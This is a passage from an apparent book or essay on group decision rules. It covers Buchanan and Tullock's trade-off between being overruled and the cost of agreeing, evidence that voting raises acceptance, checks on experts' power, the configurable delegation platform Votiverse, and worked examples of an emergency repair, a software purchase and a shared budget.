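Each member faces two burdens that depend on how many people must agree. The first is the harm from decisions that go against the member's interests, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. This harm is highest if any one person can commit the whole group, falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because each member can then block anything harmful. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises slowly at first and then very steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of nine,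 its supporters can replace someone who demands too much, but if it needs all nine, every member can hold out for most of the benefit.

Plotted against the number who must agree, one cost slopes down and the other slopes up, and their sum usually forms a curve with its lowest point somewhere between the extremes. The following invented costs, in pounds per member per year, show how this might work for nine people:

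| Members who must agree | Cost of being overruled | Cost of agreeing | Total | Total if being overruled costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 | 36 | 3 | 39 | 147 |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 27 | 75 |
| 6 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 52 |
| 7 | 4 | 23 | 27 | 39 |
| 8 | 1 | 36 | 37 | 40 |
| 9 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The best requirement is agreement from six of the nine members. If bad decisions do four times as much harm, it rises to seven. If they do a quarter as much, it falls to three, so the group might let any three members order stationery. A simple majority of five is never the best requirement in this example, and Buchanan and Tullock find no general reason to prefer it over others. They conclude that a group should have several rules and require wider agreement for decisions that could take away someone's property or rights.

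One example is the "20 per cent protest rule" in some American cities. If the owners of a fifth of the nearby property object to an exception to the zoning rules, the city cannot grant it. Four fifths of the owners must therefore consent, at least tacitly, which is much easier to arrange than the consent of all.

A dictatorship has almost no cost of agreement. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock call it the most efficient rule if only that cost is counted. But members who think they might disagree with the dictator, and suffer for it, have no good reason to hand over important decisions. Buchanan and Tullock distinguish a dictatorship from a rule that lets anyone commit the group. If any tenant could order repairs at everyone's expense, each would order too many, because the others would pay most of the bill. One caretaker with sole authority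 would probably cost the tenants less.

The theory needs adjusting for rankings. In the nine-person example, requiring six members to agree would place B above C but leave both comparisons with A undecided, since B and C each beat A by only five to four. The group would then keep its existing arrangement, and the delay could also do harm, for example if a roof is leaking. Methods such as Borda always produce a result, so nobody can block a decision by withholding agreement. The main burden on members is then the time it takes to study and rank the solutions.

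The theory is also of little help with problems that require expertise. A tenant who prefers a useless repair loses nothing by being overruled, and a group can unanimously choose a repair that fails.

### Do people accept a result more readily if they voted?

Two experiments published in 2010 suggest that they do. The economist Benjamin Olken studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local development projects. Some randomly selected villages held a direct vote, and in the others representatives chose at a meeting. Direct voting had little effect on which projects the villages chose, but it made villagers much more satisfied with the projects, and they said they were more willing to contribute. Olken's main findings concern what people said, which may differ from what they would do if asked for money or labour.

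In a laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, participants played a game in which each could gain by letting a partner down, though both did better if they cooperated. The participants voted on whether to fine players who let a partner down. A computer then sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random. The fine increased cooperation more when the participants had voted it in than when the computer had imposed it. This held among people who had voted the same way, so the tendency of cooperative people to vote for fines does not fully explain the difference.

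These results support the Vroom-Yetton model's attention to acceptance and count against dictatorship when a decision depends on everyone's effort. They do not show that equal weighting is necessary, because neither experiment tested delegation to a trusted colleague or compared ways of counting votes. A member who delegates freely may accept the result as readily as one who votes.

### Dividing the work between experts and members

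When a decision mixes factual questions with questions about what people want, a group can use different rules for different parts of it. For example, experts can remove solutions that would not work, and everyone can rank the rest. A roofer might reject any repair that would not last five years, and the tenants could then choose among the others by price, noise and appearance.

Removing a solution also gives the expert some control over the winner. In the nine-person example, B wins under pairwise majority, but if the expert removes B, C wins by five votes to four. Removing one solution cannot make A win, because A loses to both of the others. But an expert who can remove two solutions can choose the winner, and is in effect a dictator. The group can limit this power by fixing the standard before anyone proposes solutions, requiring the expert to state which part of the standard each rejected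 solution failed, and letting a second expert check the rejections.

Members can also set the criteria and let a few experts apply them, much as the food-rescue software applied people's weights to each donation.

If experts choose the scoring scales, they can change the result even when members set the weights. Suppose tenants give 60 per cent of the weight to price and 40 per cent to durability, and a roofer gives two repairs a score out of ten on each criterion. A patch gets 10 for price and 3 for durability, for a weighted score of 7.2. A new roof gets 2 for price and 10 for durability, for a weighted score of 5.2. If the roofer decides that the new roof is affordable and gives it 6 for price, its weighted score rises to 7.6 and it wins, although neither the tenants' weights nor the price of either repair has changed. Members therefore have to decide which prices score 2 and which score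 6, as well as how much price matters.

### Who chooses the rule?

A vote on the rule would need its own rule, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock stop the regress by assuming that a group chooses its rules unanimously. They think this is more realistic than it sounds, because people who do not know which side they will be on in future decisions have similar reasons to want a good rule. They compare such people to players who agree on the rules of a game before seeing their cards.

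Once people know the rankings, this common interest disappears. In the nine-person example, plurality elects A, instant runoff elects C and pairwise majority elects B. If the nine vote on which of these rules to use, and each wants the rule that elects their favourite, four support plurality, three support instant runoff and two support pairwise majority, the same split as in their first choices. Each rule wins if the group uses it to count this vote.

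A group should therefore fix the rule before anyone submits a ranking, and preferably before anyone proposes a solution. The rule has to cover ties, the minimum turnout and any delegation settings, because these can change the winner too. In the three-person example, changing only the decay rate changed the winner from s2 to s3.

Choosing a rule early does not guarantee that it will be neutral. According to Buchanan and Tullock, people can benefit from a biased rule only if they foresee the issues that will arise and how each rule would decide them, expect to gain more on some issues than they lose on others, and persuade everyone else to accept the rule. A stable faction may find the outcomes easy to foresee. If a firm's day shift has always outnumbered its night shift, the day shift knows that simple majority will favour it and has little reason to agree to anything else. Buchanan and Tullock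 accept that their analysis has little relevance to a group with such a lasting division. In many organisations, the members have no say because the owner or whoever sets up the software picks the rule.

### A platform with adjustable rules

Macrini (2026), in *Votiverse*, presents an open-source platform that lets each organisation configure its own rule. Two yes-or-no settings control delegation. One determines whether people can formally declare themselves as candidates to represent others. The other determines whether delegates can pass on the votes they receive. Together they produce four families:

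| | Votes cannot move on | Votes can move on |
|---|---|---|
| No declared candidates | Direct democracy, with no delegation | Delegation to anyone, in chains of any length |
| Declared candidates | A chosen candidate votes for you | Delegation in chains, with candidates' profiles to help people choose |

In every configuration that allows delegation, members can limit a delegation to a topic or a single issue, withdraw it at any time before voting closes, and override it by voting themselves. Organisations also choose the voting method, the minimum turnout, the length of the discussion, and whether ballots and running totals are secret. They can start from one of six ready-made configurations, including one modelled on Swiss referendums and one for representatives.

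The table leaves out some rules, although Macrini describes its four families as covering every possibility. One omission is Rodriguez's one-step delegation, which lets a person rely on a friend who has not declared as a candidate and who cannot pass the vote on. The two settings also don't provide for a dictatorship, weights based on competence, or votes that lose strength as they are passed on. The platform doesn't limit the length of a chain and relies on warnings when votes become concentrated. These warnings may not be enough, since similar information had almost no effect in the boxes experiment by Mooers and colleagues.

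Proposals can include predictions with a measurable result and a deadline, such as "this repair will keep the top floor dry for two winters". When the deadline arrives, members report what happened. These reports could help groups choose better rules over time. On expert problems, they would build the track records that competence weights require, though a person might have to make dozens of predictions before their record was informative.

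People can use the software, but Macrini reports no trial of it. The paper lists as open questions whether easy delegation makes people deliberate less and whether tracking predictions changes anyone's behaviour. It offers no evidence about which configuration works best for which decision.

### An emergency, a purchase and a budget

Suppose water starts coming through the ceiling of a block of flats at night, and someone has to decide whether to cut the power, move people out or call an emergency roofer. Rodriguez's table allows either delegation or a dictatorship for an expert problem and does not include time as a factor. Under the quick version of the Vroom-Yetton model, the caretaker should decide alone if they have the necessary information and the tenants will cooperate. If the caretaker does not know where the wiring runs, they should ask the tenant who does, then decide.

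The tenants can roughly estimate the value of consulting everyone. If the caretaker is right 80 per cent of the time and sixteen tenants are each right 60 per cent of the time, combining their judgements with the best weights raises accuracy to about 86 per cent. If a wrong decision would cost £5,000, those six percentage points are worth about £300. The caretaker should therefore decide alone if collecting the votes would allow more than £300 of extra water damage. The tenants should appoint the caretaker and a deputy in advance, because a dictator who is away that night cannot provide a ranking. They should also limit this authority to the emergency, since the permanent repair can wait for a slower rule.

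Suppose a firm is choosing new accounting software for forty staff. The manager lacks information, there is no set way to solve the problem, and the staff will have to use whatever the firm buys. The Vroom-Yetton model rules out the first three procedures. If the staff share the firm's goals, it also rules out the fourth, which leaves a group decision. If each department only wants the package that suits its own work, then under the model, the manager should consult the staff together and then decide. A long contract also makes a mistake expensive, which is a reason for wider agreement by Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning.

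Dividing the work suits this purchase better than any single rule. The firm can publish its security and legal requirements before it invites bids, and have two specialists check the packages separately. Everyone who will use the software then tries and ranks the remaining packages. Borda is a reasonable way to combine these rankings if the firm wants to avoid a package that some staff strongly dislike, provided the list does not contain several versions of one product. The specialists' rankings should have no extra weight at this stage, because the specialists have already removed the packages that fail on the points they understand best.

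A shared budget is mostly a value problem. Suppose ten members of a residents' association have £10,000 a year to spend. Six always want money for the playground and four always want it for the garden. Rodriguez rates direct democracy as suitable and many-step delegation as very suitable, but the two give the same result if all ten vote. Under the Vroom-Yetton model, the group should decide, because no answer is better for the association than another and everyone has to accept the result. The model doesn't include a way to count, but Rodriguez suggests a weighted average when the solutions are numbers, as they are here.

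A simple majority vote gives the playground all £10,000 every year. Requiring unanimity would protect the gardeners but also let one person block all spending. If each member divides the budget and the association averages the divisions, the playground gets £6,000 and the garden £4,000. This works when the projects can be any size. If the only playground project costs £8,000, the association could instead give the whole budget to one project each year, choosing the playground in about three years out of five.

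Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If one of the gardeners wants an even split, an honest report would lower the garden's share to £3,500, so that person does better by asking for everything to go to the garden. The association could limit the effect by deciding some shares before anyone knows what the year's projects will be, and voting only on the rest.
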